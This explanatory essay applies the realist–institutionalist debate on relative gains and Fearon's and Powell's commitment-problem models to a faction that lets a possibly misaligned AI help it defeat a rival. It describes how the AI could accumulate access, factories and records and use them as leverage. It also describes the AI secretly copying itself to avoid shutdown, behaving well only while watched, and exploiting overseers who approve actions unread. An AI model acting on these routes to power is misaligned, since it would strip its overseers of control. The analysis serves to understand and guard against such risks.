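# Relative gains and the power an AI acquires by helping one faction against another

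## Absolute and relative gains among a faction, its rival and an AI

In the study of international relations, an absolute gain is how much better off a party is than before, and a relative gain is how much more it gains than another party. Two countries that sign a trade treaty may both grow richer, which is an absolute gain for each. If one grows richer faster, it also makes a relative gain over the other. Scholars argued through the 1980s and 1990s about which matters more to governments deciding whether to cooperate.

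The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people can use AI systems against each other. A group that accepts an AI's help against an opponent may gain power relative to the opponent but lose power relative to the AI. The original scholarly debate was about states, so its application to AI systems is mostly inference.

Suppose a government is at war with a neighbour of almost equal strength. Its armed forces use an AI system to plan supply routes, break into the neighbour's networks and run drone factories, and this help lets them win. The government is the faction, the human group that accepts the AI's help. A faction could also be a party, an army or a company. The neighbour is the rival, the human group the faction is trying to defeat. The system is a misaligned AI, meaning that its goals differ from those of the people it serves, though nobody in the government knows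 this. If the AI wanted exactly what the government wants, there would be no puzzle, because its new capacities would in effect be the government's own.

Suppose a single scale could measure what the faction, its rival and the AI can each do to the others against their resistance. No such scale exists, and the figures here are only illustrative.

| | Before the help | After the victory | Change | Share of all power before | Share after |
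|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faction | 50 | 70 | +20 | 50% | 61% |
| Rival | 40 | 5 | −35 | 40% | 4% |
| AI | 10 | 40 | +30 | 10% | 35% |

The faction's lead over the rival has grown from 10 units to 65, so the war looks like a triumph if only those two are compared. Over the same months the AI has acquired passwords, factories and data centres, and the ratio of the faction's power to the AI's has fallen from 5:1 to 1.75:1. The faction is still the strongest of the three by a wide margin. Whether it has reason to regret the bargain depends on how much weight it should give to the AI's gains, which is close to the question the scholars of international relations were debating.

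### The dispute between realists and institutionalists

Both sides of the debate assume anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an insecure state has to ask who will gain more from a deal, not just whether both parties will gain. Even if both would gain a lot, he reasoned, the partner that gains more may later use the surplus to damage or destroy the other.

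In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted the realist assumption that states are rational egoists, who judge outcomes only by their own welfare, but argued that realist pessimism "does not necessarily follow" from it. His argument relies heavily on the Prisoners' Dilemma, a standard game in which two players score 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and score 2 when they could have scored 3. On this account, states often fail to cooperate even when their interests overlap because neither can count on the other to keep the bargain, and institutions can help by supplying information and making promises more credible. Realists already accept that states form alliances against a common enemy, and Keohane saw no logical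 or empirical reason why mutual interests should be limited to such cases.

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) answered that this account was incomplete. States fear that a partner will cheat, and also that it will keep its promises but gain more than they do. In a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Grieco wrote that a state with this second fear "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment" to an arrangement in which its partners gain more, even when its own absolute gains are large. Grieco could also cite Arthur Stein, a theorist of international institutions from the opposing camp, who had conceded that the assumption of absolute gains was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest".

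In the war, the government can look for cheating by the AI, such as sabotage or false reports from the drone factories. But the AI can also make a relative gain without cheating. It can carry out every order faithfully and still finish the war with four times the power it had at the start, and an inspector who checks only the quality of its work will find nothing wrong.

By the mid-1990s the argument had moved from whether relative gains matter to when they do. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that their effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. Robert Powell traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, above all the threat of force, rather than to their preferences. In a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's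 assumptions avoided the realist argument.

Keohane and Martin (1995) concluded in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that how much relative gains matter depends on conditions such as the number of major actors and whether military advantage lies with attack or defence. They added that institutions can ease the fear of unequal gains as well as the fear of cheating, for example by disclosing alliance members' military spending and capacities. Their position is far from Waltz's, but they also conceded that Keohane's 1984 book had paid too little attention to how partners divide their gains.

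### Grieco's formula applied to the war

Grieco put the realist claim into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If k is zero, the state cares only about absolute gains. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

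Lieshout tested the formula on a state that expects to gain 25 from a deal while its partner gains 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the state refuses because the partner gains more. Under the formula with k at 0.7, however, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout reasonably took this as a sign that the formula and the rule are inconsistent. But the formula is more useful because it gives a threshold. A state can tolerate a partner's larger gain if k is below V divided by (W − V), about 0.71 in Lieshout's case.

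With k at 1 in the formula, a player who defects alone in Keohane's game scores 7 instead of 4, and the victim scores −2 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, and mutual defection still gives each 2. The one-time gain from cheating rises from 1 to 4, but the loss from falling back into mutual defection is still only 1. A concern with relative gains therefore also makes the cheating problem worse, at least in this game.

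In the war the faction gains 20 and the AI gains 30. If the faction compares itself only with the AI, U = 20 − 10k. The help is worth 10 to the faction if k is 1, nothing if k is 2, and −10 if k is 3. The help has negative value only if the faction gives each unit of the gap more than twice the weight it gives a unit of its own gain.

That calculation leaves out the rival, since Grieco wrote the formula for two states. One way to extend it is to add the gap between the faction and the rival. The faction gained 20 while the rival lost 35, a gap of 55 in the faction's favour. If r is the faction's sensitivity towards the rival and a its sensitivity towards the AI, then U = 20 + 55r − 10a. With equal sensitivities, the faction always benefits from the help, because its gap with the rival is larger than its gap with the AI. U is negative only when a exceeds 2 + 5.5r. To refuse the help, the faction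 would therefore need some reason beyond this arithmetic to fear the AI's gains several times as much as the rival's.

Uncertainty about the AI's goals raises the threshold for k again. If the AI is loyal, its 30 new units count on the government's side and the government's gain is 50. At even odds of loyalty and misalignment, and again leaving out the rival, k would have to exceed 7 before the expected value fell below zero. With one chance in ten of misalignment, it would have to exceed 47. But a linear formula is a poor guide for values of k that high, because a number of units does not fully measure a government's permanent loss of control over its own country.

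Lieshout made two further points about Grieco's reasoning, which have opposite implications here. One concerns the baseline. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it will accept an ally's larger gain, however reluctantly, and Grieco's condition for refusing a deal doesn't account for this. Suppose the government had been losing and would have ended the war with 20 units without the AI's help. It then gains 50 units from the help, more than the AI's 30, and U is 50 + 20k, which is positive whatever k is. If the AI had stayed at 10 units, the ratio of the government's units to the AI's would have been 2:1 without the help, hardly better than the 1.75:1 with it. The worry about relative gains is strongest for a faction that could have managed without help.

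Lieshout also argued that sensitivity to the gap changes with circumstances. A state that is far stronger than its partner can ignore the partner's gains. Those gains look more threatening as the difference in power shrinks, and Lieshout expected the same effect as the distance between the two shrinks. An AI that works inside the government's own networks is at almost no distance. By this reasoning, a government will use a low k when it weighs the offer at 5:1 and a higher k when it looks back at 1.75:1. If k rises from 1 to 3 during the war, the government accepts help that it values at 10 and later values the same help at −10.

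### An argument in five premises

A more direct argument against accepting the help concerns what the AI could do with its gains after the victory. It has five premises.

1. A faction's security depends on its standing towards every party able to harm it.
2. Helping gives the AI assets that outlast the task.
3. The faction becomes less able to do without the AI.
4. Victory over the rival removes a counterweight to the AI.
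5. The AI cannot bind itself to the terms on which it first gave its help.

Help that defeats the rival can therefore leave the faction worse off. Only the premise about security comes more or less directly from the realists, and even that one has to be extended to cover an AI. Realists treat states as the relevant actors because, in Lieshout's account, states are better equipped for violence than anyone else. Lieshout calls this a decision about method. If the criterion is the ability to do harm, then an AI that runs weapons factories and military networks arguably qualifies as a relevant actor too.

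The AI could also profit from its position without attacking anyone. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also influence how they settle their disputes. If the same holds for an AI, it could get its way on some questions just because the government knows how damaging a confrontation would be.

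The analogy is weakest in its assumption of anarchy. No state has authority over another, but a government owns the machines its AI runs on and can, at least at first, switch them off. People do not usually worry about the relative gains of their own tools, but rulers have long worried more about the growing power of their armies than of their postal services, because an army can stop obeying. The realist argument applies to an AI to the extent that the government's authority over it might fail in the same way.

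The result depends heavily on whether the AI's assets last beyond the war. If the government could take back every password and factory on the day of victory, the AI would return to 10 units, the faction would keep its 70, and the ratio between them would improve to 7:1. Assets that are hard to take back, such as knowledge of how the government's defences work, matter most for the argument. They give the AI leverage, which is the ability to harm a partner or withhold what it needs.

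The AI's leverage grows with the government's dependence, which is how much the government would lose without the AI, given its alternatives. Suppose the government has 70 units and would still have 60 if it removed the AI. Those 60 units are its disagreement payoff, meaning what it is left with if cooperation breaks down, and its dependence is 10. If it has dismissed its supply officers and closed the factories that people ran, removing the AI might leave it with 30, and its dependence is then 40. Part of the difference is exit cost, the time, money and lost performance involved in removing a helper. Keohane made the related point that any bargain between states reflects which side needs agreement more, and that a weak state does not become an equal by signing freely.

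Dependence may also make the government less attentive to relative gains. Lieshout argued that the more a state has specialised within an arrangement, and so the more it has invested in it, the more it cares about its own gains and the less about the gap between them and its partner's. Lieshout welcomed this as a reason why cooperation between states can survive hard times. It is less welcome when the partner is a misaligned AI, because the government would stop watching the gap just as it became dangerous.

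The AI may in turn depend on people for all of its electricity, repairs and new chips. Its independence is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. An AI with 40 units but very little independence can do much less harm than one would expect from the table.

Defeating the rival removes a possible partner for the government and also one for the AI. Before the war, the two human groups had 90 units between them against the AI's 10. Afterwards they have 75 against 40, and the government holds 70 of the 75. If the AI had turned on the government while the rival was still strong, the rival might have sided with the government, since it would have had its own reasons to fear the AI. It could equally have sided with the AI. Together, the rival and the AI had 50 units before the war, the same as the government, but afterwards they have only 45 against the government's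 70. The balance between the two effects depends on who would have joined whom.

The AI's gain becomes a danger rather than a nuisance because of the commitment problem, which is that a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms. At 10 units, the AI has little choice but to accept the government's conditions. It can promise to keep to them afterwards, and might intend to, but at 40 units it can ask for more, and no court can hold it to the promise. States face the same difficulty with one another. Keohane and Martin would answer that institutions can make commitments more credible. Allies disclose their military capacities to one another, and an AI's holdings and the systems it controls could be regularly disclosed in the same way. The government could then see how large the gap has become, but this helps only if it finds out while it can still remove the AI without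 losing too much.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the government could end up worse off, not that it will. On the day of victory it has 70 units, and nobody has taken anything from it. It ends up worse off only if the AI later uses its position to take more than the rival's defeat was worth.

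## Why a partner's larger gain can become a loss

A state that doesn't care how it ranks against others can still have good reason to fear a partner's larger gain. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) shows why with a simple game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of what each party can do and what it gets as a result. Other scholars had mostly traced the dispute between realists and institutionalists to different assumptions about what states want. Powell kept the states' aims fixed and varied the circumstances in which states pursue them.

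Two states, each wanting only to end up as well off as possible, make a deal that benefits one more than the other. The state that gains more could later use its lead to attack or threaten the other. If it would lose more than it gained by fighting, the lead is harmless and the weaker state keeps its smaller gain. Otherwise, the weaker state will later lose part of what it has, and it has to subtract that loss from its gain from the deal. It then behaves as if it cared about relative gains, although its preferences have not changed.

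*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a bargaining game whose rules can be used for a numerical example. Two states each hold half of a territory worth 100. The winner of a war takes everything, but the war destroys a fraction d of the value, so a state that would win with probability p can expect 100 × p × (1 − d) from fighting. Suppose a trade deal gives one state 5 and its partner 20, and the partner buys weapons that raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%.

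If war destroys 30% of the territory's value, fighting was worth 35 to the partner before the deal and is worth 56 after it. That is more than the 50 it holds, so it can demand another 6. The weaker state will give way, because conceding leaves it with 44 and fighting would leave it with an expected 14. It has gained 5 from trade but lost 6 in territory, so it should have refused the deal. If war destroys half of the value, fighting is worth only 40 to the partner, so the partner has no credible threat and the weaker state keeps its gain of 5 from trade.

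If we fitted Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), to this state, we would estimate its sensitivity k at 0.4 when war destroys 30% of the value and at zero when war destroys half. The state wants the same thing in both cases, so on Powell's account k is something to explain.

In an exchange with Powell (Grieco et al., 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the value of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. In a note in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell wrote that Grieco's formula could be a "reduced form", a short equation that sums up the results of a longer model. But Grieco seemed to claim that every state's utility must contain a separate term for relative gains, which Powell thought might be true of a particular model but not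 of all models.

Grieco's objection matters less for the faction and its AI than it did for the original debate, because the case for caution requires only a later loss that the faction would mind for its own sake. The faction might also dislike being outranked by a machine, which Powell's approach would not capture, but the case doesn't depend on that dislike.

### Wagner and Miller's objection to the debate

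Political scientists R. Harrison Wagner and Steven Miller think that scholars framed the debate over absolute and relative gains badly. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, adopts the argument in Wagner's 2007 book *War and the State* that all gains are relative once states bargain over something divisible. When two players split a dollar, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a benefit of the agreement, separate from what the two states had divided.

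This is correct when the amount to divide is fixed, but war and cooperation both change that amount. The AI's help increases the total, which the faction and the AI then compete to divide. The faction will overlook this competition if it considers only the total. But if it considers only how the total is split, it may turn down help that would have left it better off.

Miller also objects to the debate's method. The two camps start from different assumptions about what states want, and watching what states do cannot settle that disagreement. In *War and the State* (2025), notes on Wagner's book of the same name, Miller lists the debate among cases where the field misuses game theory to judge "approaches" that pass for theories. Miller credits Powell with a better method, which resembles the way economists study firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it faces many competitors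 or none, so they explain differences in its behaviour by differences in the market.

Miller also doubts that the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, the institutionalists' favourite model, fits international politics. In Miller's version, each player loses 3 over three rounds of mutual cooperation and 15 over three rounds of mutual defection, so cooperation looks attractive. But one player may be able to eliminate the other before the third round, in which case the game is no longer a Prisoners' Dilemma. Miller thinks both camps have said too little about why parties fail to keep agreements that would benefit them.

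### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) reasoned that fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to war. He did not think anarchy explained the failure to reach one, because the lack of a world police force is not a reason to choose war over a settlement. He accepted other explanations, including that states have reasons to misrepresent what they know about their own strength and resolve, and that they face a commitment problem.

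Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Threatening to punish cheating later doesn't help, because the victim would be dead.

The same difficulty arises when one state expects to grow stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless later, so the declining state may attack while it still can. In Fearon's version, neither state has secrets or changes its aims, and the declining state is no safer for understanding the other perfectly.

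Powell worked out how large the change in power has to be. Two parties divide a flow of benefits, period after period, and either can use force to lock in an expected share at the cost of destroying some of the flow. The party that is weak for now must offer the other at least what force would bring it. It can hand over everything in the current period. It cannot credibly promise to accept less in the future than it will by then be able to take. Bargaining fails if

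δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Party 1 is growing stronger. M₁ and M₂ are what each party can secure by force, B is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is the weight the parties give to the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus that cooperation adds to what the two could secure separately. If the parties are patient and war would destroy a fraction d of the benefits, they fight when the rising party's chance of winning grows by more than d/(1 − d) in one period. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

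Powell showed that the same condition applies to concessions that themselves strengthen the other side, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. The faction is in a position more like these than like that of a country whose neighbour's economy is growing, because the faction itself hands the AI the passwords and factories.

Applying the theory to an AI as one of the bargaining parties is an inference. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's explanations to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. The bargaining parties in that paper are states, and AI is what they are competing for.

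### A worked example in two periods

Suppose the faction and the AI bargain once before the AI gives the help that wins the war and once after the victory, and always split the surplus evenly. The units now measure what each party ends up with, such as wealth and control over policy, rather than power.

| | Before the help | After the victory |
|---|---|---|
| Total to divide | 100 | 160 |
| Faction's disagreement payoff | 60 | 20 |
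| AI's disagreement payoff | 0 | 50 |
| Surplus | 40 | 90 |
| Faction receives | 80 | 65 |
| AI receives | 20 | 95 |

Before the help, the faction's disagreement payoff, which is what it would have if cooperation broke down, is 60. The AI's is zero, because the faction could switch it off. They split the surplus of 40 from cooperating equally, so the faction gets 80 and the AI gets 20. By the end of the war, the faction has dismissed many of the people who could do the AI's work, so the faction's disagreement payoff has fallen to 20. The AI now controls enough to secure 50 by itself.

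The faction has lost 15 units in absolute terms, so it would regret the bargain even if its k were zero. With even splits, a party receives half of the total plus half of its lead in disagreement payoffs. The total has grown by 60, but the faction's lead has fallen by 90, from +60 to −30. The faction ends up worse off whenever its lead falls by more than the total grows.

The AI could promise to leave the faction 90 and take 70 for itself, which would be better for both than stopping at 80 and 20. But after the victory, the AI would have to give up 25 units to keep its promise, and nothing obliges it to do so. A faction that foresees this will stop at 80 and 20, and the two will forgo 60 units they could have shared.

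The AI could try to compensate the faction in advance. The most it can give up in the first period is its entire 20, which would more than cover a single later loss of 15. But if the war lasts one year and the peace lasts ten, the faction loses 15 a year for a total of 150, far more than the AI can offer. An early commitment that the AI could not later undo would protect the faction better, if the faction could find one.

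An even split is also a fairly generous assumption for the faction. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the other side just enough that fighting isn't worthwhile. Under that rule, the faction would get only 20 after the victory and the AI would get 140.

However, the faction does not know that the AI is misaligned. If a loyal AI's share again counts as the faction's own, the faction has 160 with the help and 100 without it. With even splits, accepting help is the better gamble unless the chance of misalignment is above 80%. If a misaligned AI could push the faction down to 20, the threshold falls to 50%. Neither threshold accounts for the possibility of a permanent loss of control.

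### Force and conversion when the partner is an AI

Powell's broad notion of power covers any costly act by which a party can lock in a share of the benefits, including a coup, a civil war or the use of bureaucratic rules to protect a policy from political opponents. This suits an AI better than the image of two armies does, because an AI that works inside a state is probably closer to officers planning a coup than to a foreign army. It could stop deliveries, lock officials out of their networks or turn drones on their owners. It could also arrange the state's systems so that nobody can remove it without great damage, much as officials can protect a programme from the next government.

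Conversion means turning a gain into something that can be used against one's partner. To convert its profits from trade, a state has to raise taxes, build weapons and train soldiers, which takes years, and its neighbours can often see it happening. An AI that runs drone factories for the war already has the weapons and only has to change their targets. Other gains are harder to convert. Passwords to the rival's networks may be of little use after the rival's defeat, as is money if the faction can freeze the AI's account.

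How large a lead a faction can let the AI gain depends as much on what the AI would lose by fighting as on its means to fight. An AI that depends more on the people who supply it would lose more by attacking them, so the faction can tolerate a larger lead.

Acting first may also bring advantages. Fearon showed that no peaceful settlement is stable if attacking rather than defending improves a side's odds by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. A faction will probably do better by switching its AI off without warning than by announcing the plan, and an AI will probably do better by secretly copying itself to other machines than by waiting to be switched off. Fearon doubted that such advantages by themselves explain many wars between states, and pointed out that the European powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. But an advantage too small to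 cause a conflict can still narrow the range of stable bargains.

Learning more about the AI would not necessarily rescue the bargain. Powell made a similar point about states, using Britain in the 1930s as his example. Britain kept making larger concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's ambitions, and became less willing to as it grew more certain. A faction that discovers its AI is misaligned has a reason to stop accepting its help, but it still has no way to make the AI's promises binding.

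An AI can be retrained, unlike a neighbouring state, and this weakens the analogy with states in the faction's favour. Fearon took each side's motives as fixed. If the AI's developers could reliably train it to keep its word, and could check that they had succeeded, its promise to take 70 would be credible.

### When to stop accepting help

A faction can accept help in stages, and some stages may benefit it much more than they harm it. The next table divides the earlier example into stages, again with even splits.

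| Help accepted so far | Total | Faction's disagreement payoff | AI's disagreement payoff | Faction receives | AI receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing work only | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Planning supply routes | 120 | 58 | 8 | 85 | 35 |
| Breaking into the rival's networks | 145 | 50 | 15 | 90 | 55 |
| Running the drone factories | 160 | 20 | 50 | 65 | 95 |

The faction does best if it accepts help with supply routes and networks but keeps the factories under human control. It then receives 90, even though the AI's share has grown faster than its own. Handing over the factories would add 15 to the total but cut the faction's lead in disagreement payoffs by 65. A faction that asks only whether the whole programme of help increases the total will hand over the factories too.

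Real transfers of power may not come in such visible steps. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, they never fight. One state makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other indifferent between fighting and conceding. The states can fight if a concession shifts power abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might, though Powell found that the shift has to be fairly large if war always destroys a share of the benefits. By analogy, an AI that acquires one password at a time may never give the faction a clear reason to break with it. Control of a weapons factory is more like the mountain pass, and the faction is more likely to see the danger before it agrees.

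The right stopping point also depends on how the war would end if the faction refused the last step. If the rival would win and leave the faction with 40, the faction should hand over the factories and accept 65, even if it knows what the AI will demand afterwards.

The faction loses by waiting to see what the AI demands. Once the AI runs the factories, the faction would get 20 by breaking with it, so the faction will keep cooperating for 65. It could have had 90 by refusing one step earlier.

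## Access, infrastructure and information an AI gains by helping

How much power the AI keeps after the victory depends on what it gained by helping. These gains can be divided into access, infrastructure and information. Access means credentials, permissions and a role in decisions. Infrastructure means the computing, factories, weapons and software that the AI builds or that people build around it. Information means what the AI learns about the faction and the rival, including their plans, weaknesses and internal disputes. These categories are a convenience for analysis, not an established taxonomy, and real systems mix all three.

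An asset is revocable if the faction can take it back without losing more than it would accept, and persistent if it keeps its value after the conflict. A login to the rival's network that the AI found for itself may be irrevocable, but it does not outlast the network. A role in the supply ministry is revocable, since one order from the minister would end it, but it is also persistent, because without that order it lasts as long as there are supplies to move.

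It also matters whether the AI could keep using an asset if the faction objected. If an AI plans the routes of a lorry fleet but a human dispatcher has to confirm every journey, the dispatcher can block any journey the AI plans. The AI uses the fleet but has no power over it, so the fleet adds nothing to the AI's 40 units of power in the earlier example. But the dispatcher has to notice that something is wrong before refusing. If the dispatcher approves 500 journeys an hour without reading them, the AI has gained some control of the fleet, even though the rules still require confirmation.

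### Access

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks, set up a task force in April 2026 to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the task force trains the agents in an isolated test environment before letting them work inside the Army's network. Humans check their work and retrain them before the agents move on to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and is working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

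Organisations promote people in much the same way, and the method has the same weakness with agents. An agent that does good work gets wider permissions whether it is loyal or only behaves well while people are checking. Eubank said that none of the command's agents had strayed, and their roles are still narrow.

Elsewhere in the US military, AI use has spread very quickly. About 80,000 people in the Defense Department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, according to an official's conference remarks reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, and about half a million used such tools almost every day. The official said the most advanced models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks.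 In May, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified systems.

These figures measure use rather than authority, and much of the use is office work. But an agent that drafts a report needs access to the underlying files. Staff built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, linked the rapid uptake to the loss of experienced staff and the extra work caused by the war with Iran. Access thus spreads through many small decisions that nobody thinks of as a transfer of power. An intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge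 and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

An AI may also gain access without the organisation's knowledge. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) summarises a WIRED report in which unnamed sources alleged that a contractor gave a login for a Pentagon system to a personal coding agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, so that it could write code and start cloud servers. The login gave the agent administrative access. The agent then appears to have sent the contractor's credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. According to Constantin's *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026), the agent ran inside the network for two months. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

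If the allegations are true, the agent got access because somebody wanted help with a routine job, and it needed no hostile goal to do damage. The episode would also show why access is only partly revocable, since an administrator can cancel the login but cannot take back the map.

Revoking access for a whole family of models takes longer than closing one account. The Pentagon needed a "fast-tracked migration" to do it (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An AI also keeps its access to the faction's own networks by default after a war, because the army still has to pay its soldiers and repair its vehicles. Access tends to bring information and infrastructure with it, since an agent can do very little without reading files and running software.

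### Infrastructure

The Maven Smart System, a digital map that Palantir built for the US military, shows how infrastructure develops around AI. AI models label possible targets in satellite and drone video, and commanders use the map to choose which weapons to send. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems.

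Every regional US command now uses Maven. Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) that the deputy defense secretary decided in March 2026 to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Maven is therefore likely to outlast the war with Iran. An army that has retired eight systems in favour of one also has fewer systems to return to if it stops using the new one.

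However, persistent infrastructure does not necessarily strengthen the AI inside it. People operate Maven, and the military could replace its models while keeping the map and the data feeds. Any power the AI had gained from the infrastructure would then pass to its replacement. A misaligned AI would gain more from a system that nobody could run without it.

Software that an AI has written can keep running after the AI is gone. The Pentagon's first procedures for "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). AI-written code gives the AI lasting leverage only if it serves the AI's purposes in some way that reviewers have missed; otherwise, its users simply own a useful tool.

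Factories and weapons come closest to power in the ordinary sense. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, argues that someone could build up an army quickly and secretly once AI can handle both design and manufacturing. In one of its scenarios, a company owns many factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive switches them to making drones when the government tries to break the company up. A human gives the order in that scenario, but a misaligned AI running the factories could convert them just as easily.

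A faction can take back a factory by force or by cutting off its electricity, unless the factory's own weapons stop it. But infrastructure is the asset that grows most directly, because factories can make machines for other factories and more computing power means more copies of the AI. Forethought estimated that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain.

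### Information and one-sided records

Whenever a faction asks an AI for help, it reveals information about itself. The version of ChatGPT on the US military's platform handles unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In October 2026 the Pentagon started a trial in which AI manages the classification and handling of sensitive material, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The AI presumably has to read that material to classify it.

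Information about the rival loses most of its value when the rival is defeated, but information about the faction the AI helped stays valuable until the facts change. An army can replace its codes in a day, but moving its bases may take years, and distrust among cabinet members can't be removed as easily as a password can be changed.

If the only record of what the AI has learned is a log on the faction's own servers, the faction can erase that information by deleting the log, whereas it could not erase a human adviser's memory. If developers have trained the model on that information, or copies exist elsewhere, the faction cannot easily check that it is gone.

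*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes the imbalance that one-sided records create. Memory power asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship is far better than the other at recording, keeping, finding and combining their shared history, and so can use that history selectively. Unlike in ordinary secrecy, both parties were present when the events happened. The asymmetry exists whether or not anyone exploits it, so a perfectly loyal AI would have the same advantage.

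Dorri and Zwick break the advantage into four dimensions: how long the records last, how accurate they are, how easy they are to find, and how well they connect across time and subjects. They propose four ways it turns into power, and each has a plausible counterpart in a war. The AI can choose which past events to bring up, for instance by reminding a general of failed offensives but not successful ones. It can control the account of what happened, such as who approved a disastrous raid. The government comes to rely on the AI for knowledge of its own past decisions. And the AI's records, taken together, come to show where particular people are easiest to influence.

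The paper is theoretical and deals with consumers and companies, and its propositions have not yet been tested. Unlike a consumer, a government keeps archives, which may be as lasting and accurate as the AI's records. The AI's advantage would then lie mainly in finding and connecting records. That advantage could still be large when officers change posts every few years and the AI stays. Dorri and Zwick expect the asymmetry to matter most in long, high-stakes relationships that cover many subjects, and running a war fits that description.

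They also note that either side can have the advantage. If a government logs everything its AI does, and the AI starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, the government has the better record of their shared history.

### What the AI keeps after the victory

The AI in the earlier example gained 30 units of power during the war. The next table divides them among six assets and gives an estimate of how much the AI keeps after the government takes back what it reasonably can. These figures are also only illustrative.

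| Asset | Units at victory | Units kept | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins to the government's networks | 6 | 2 | The government cancels most of them |
| Logins to the rival's networks | 4 | 0 | The networks no longer matter |
| Drone factories | 10 | 5 | The government takes back half |
| Software the AI has written | 2 | 2 | Nobody has time to rewrite it |
| Knowledge of the government's defences | 5 | 4 | The government changes its codes but not its bases |
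| Knowledge of the rival's plans | 3 | 0 | The rival has lost |

The AI keeps 13 of the 30 units and ends up with 23. If the government still has 70, the ratio of its units to the AI's is about 3:1, compared with 1.75:1 if the AI keeps everything and 7:1 if it keeps nothing. The AI loses seven of the other 17 units because the rival has been beaten, but it loses the remaining ten only if the government takes them back. The calculation assumes that the government loses nothing by acting. A faction that has just won a war with the AI's help may see no reason to take anything back.

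### Forethought on armies and governments

Forethought points out that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can leak a plan or carry it out slowly. If leaders replace these people with obedient AI systems, they remove a check on their power that exists without any law. The same applies to bodies meant to restrain leaders, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would also let a government fully exercise legal powers for which it now lacks enough staff.

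According to the study, armies are likely to be cautious, but competition and crises are likely to override their caution. In its military scenario, officials buy robots to replace soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state wants the robots to obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. A coup could succeed even if robots made up only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

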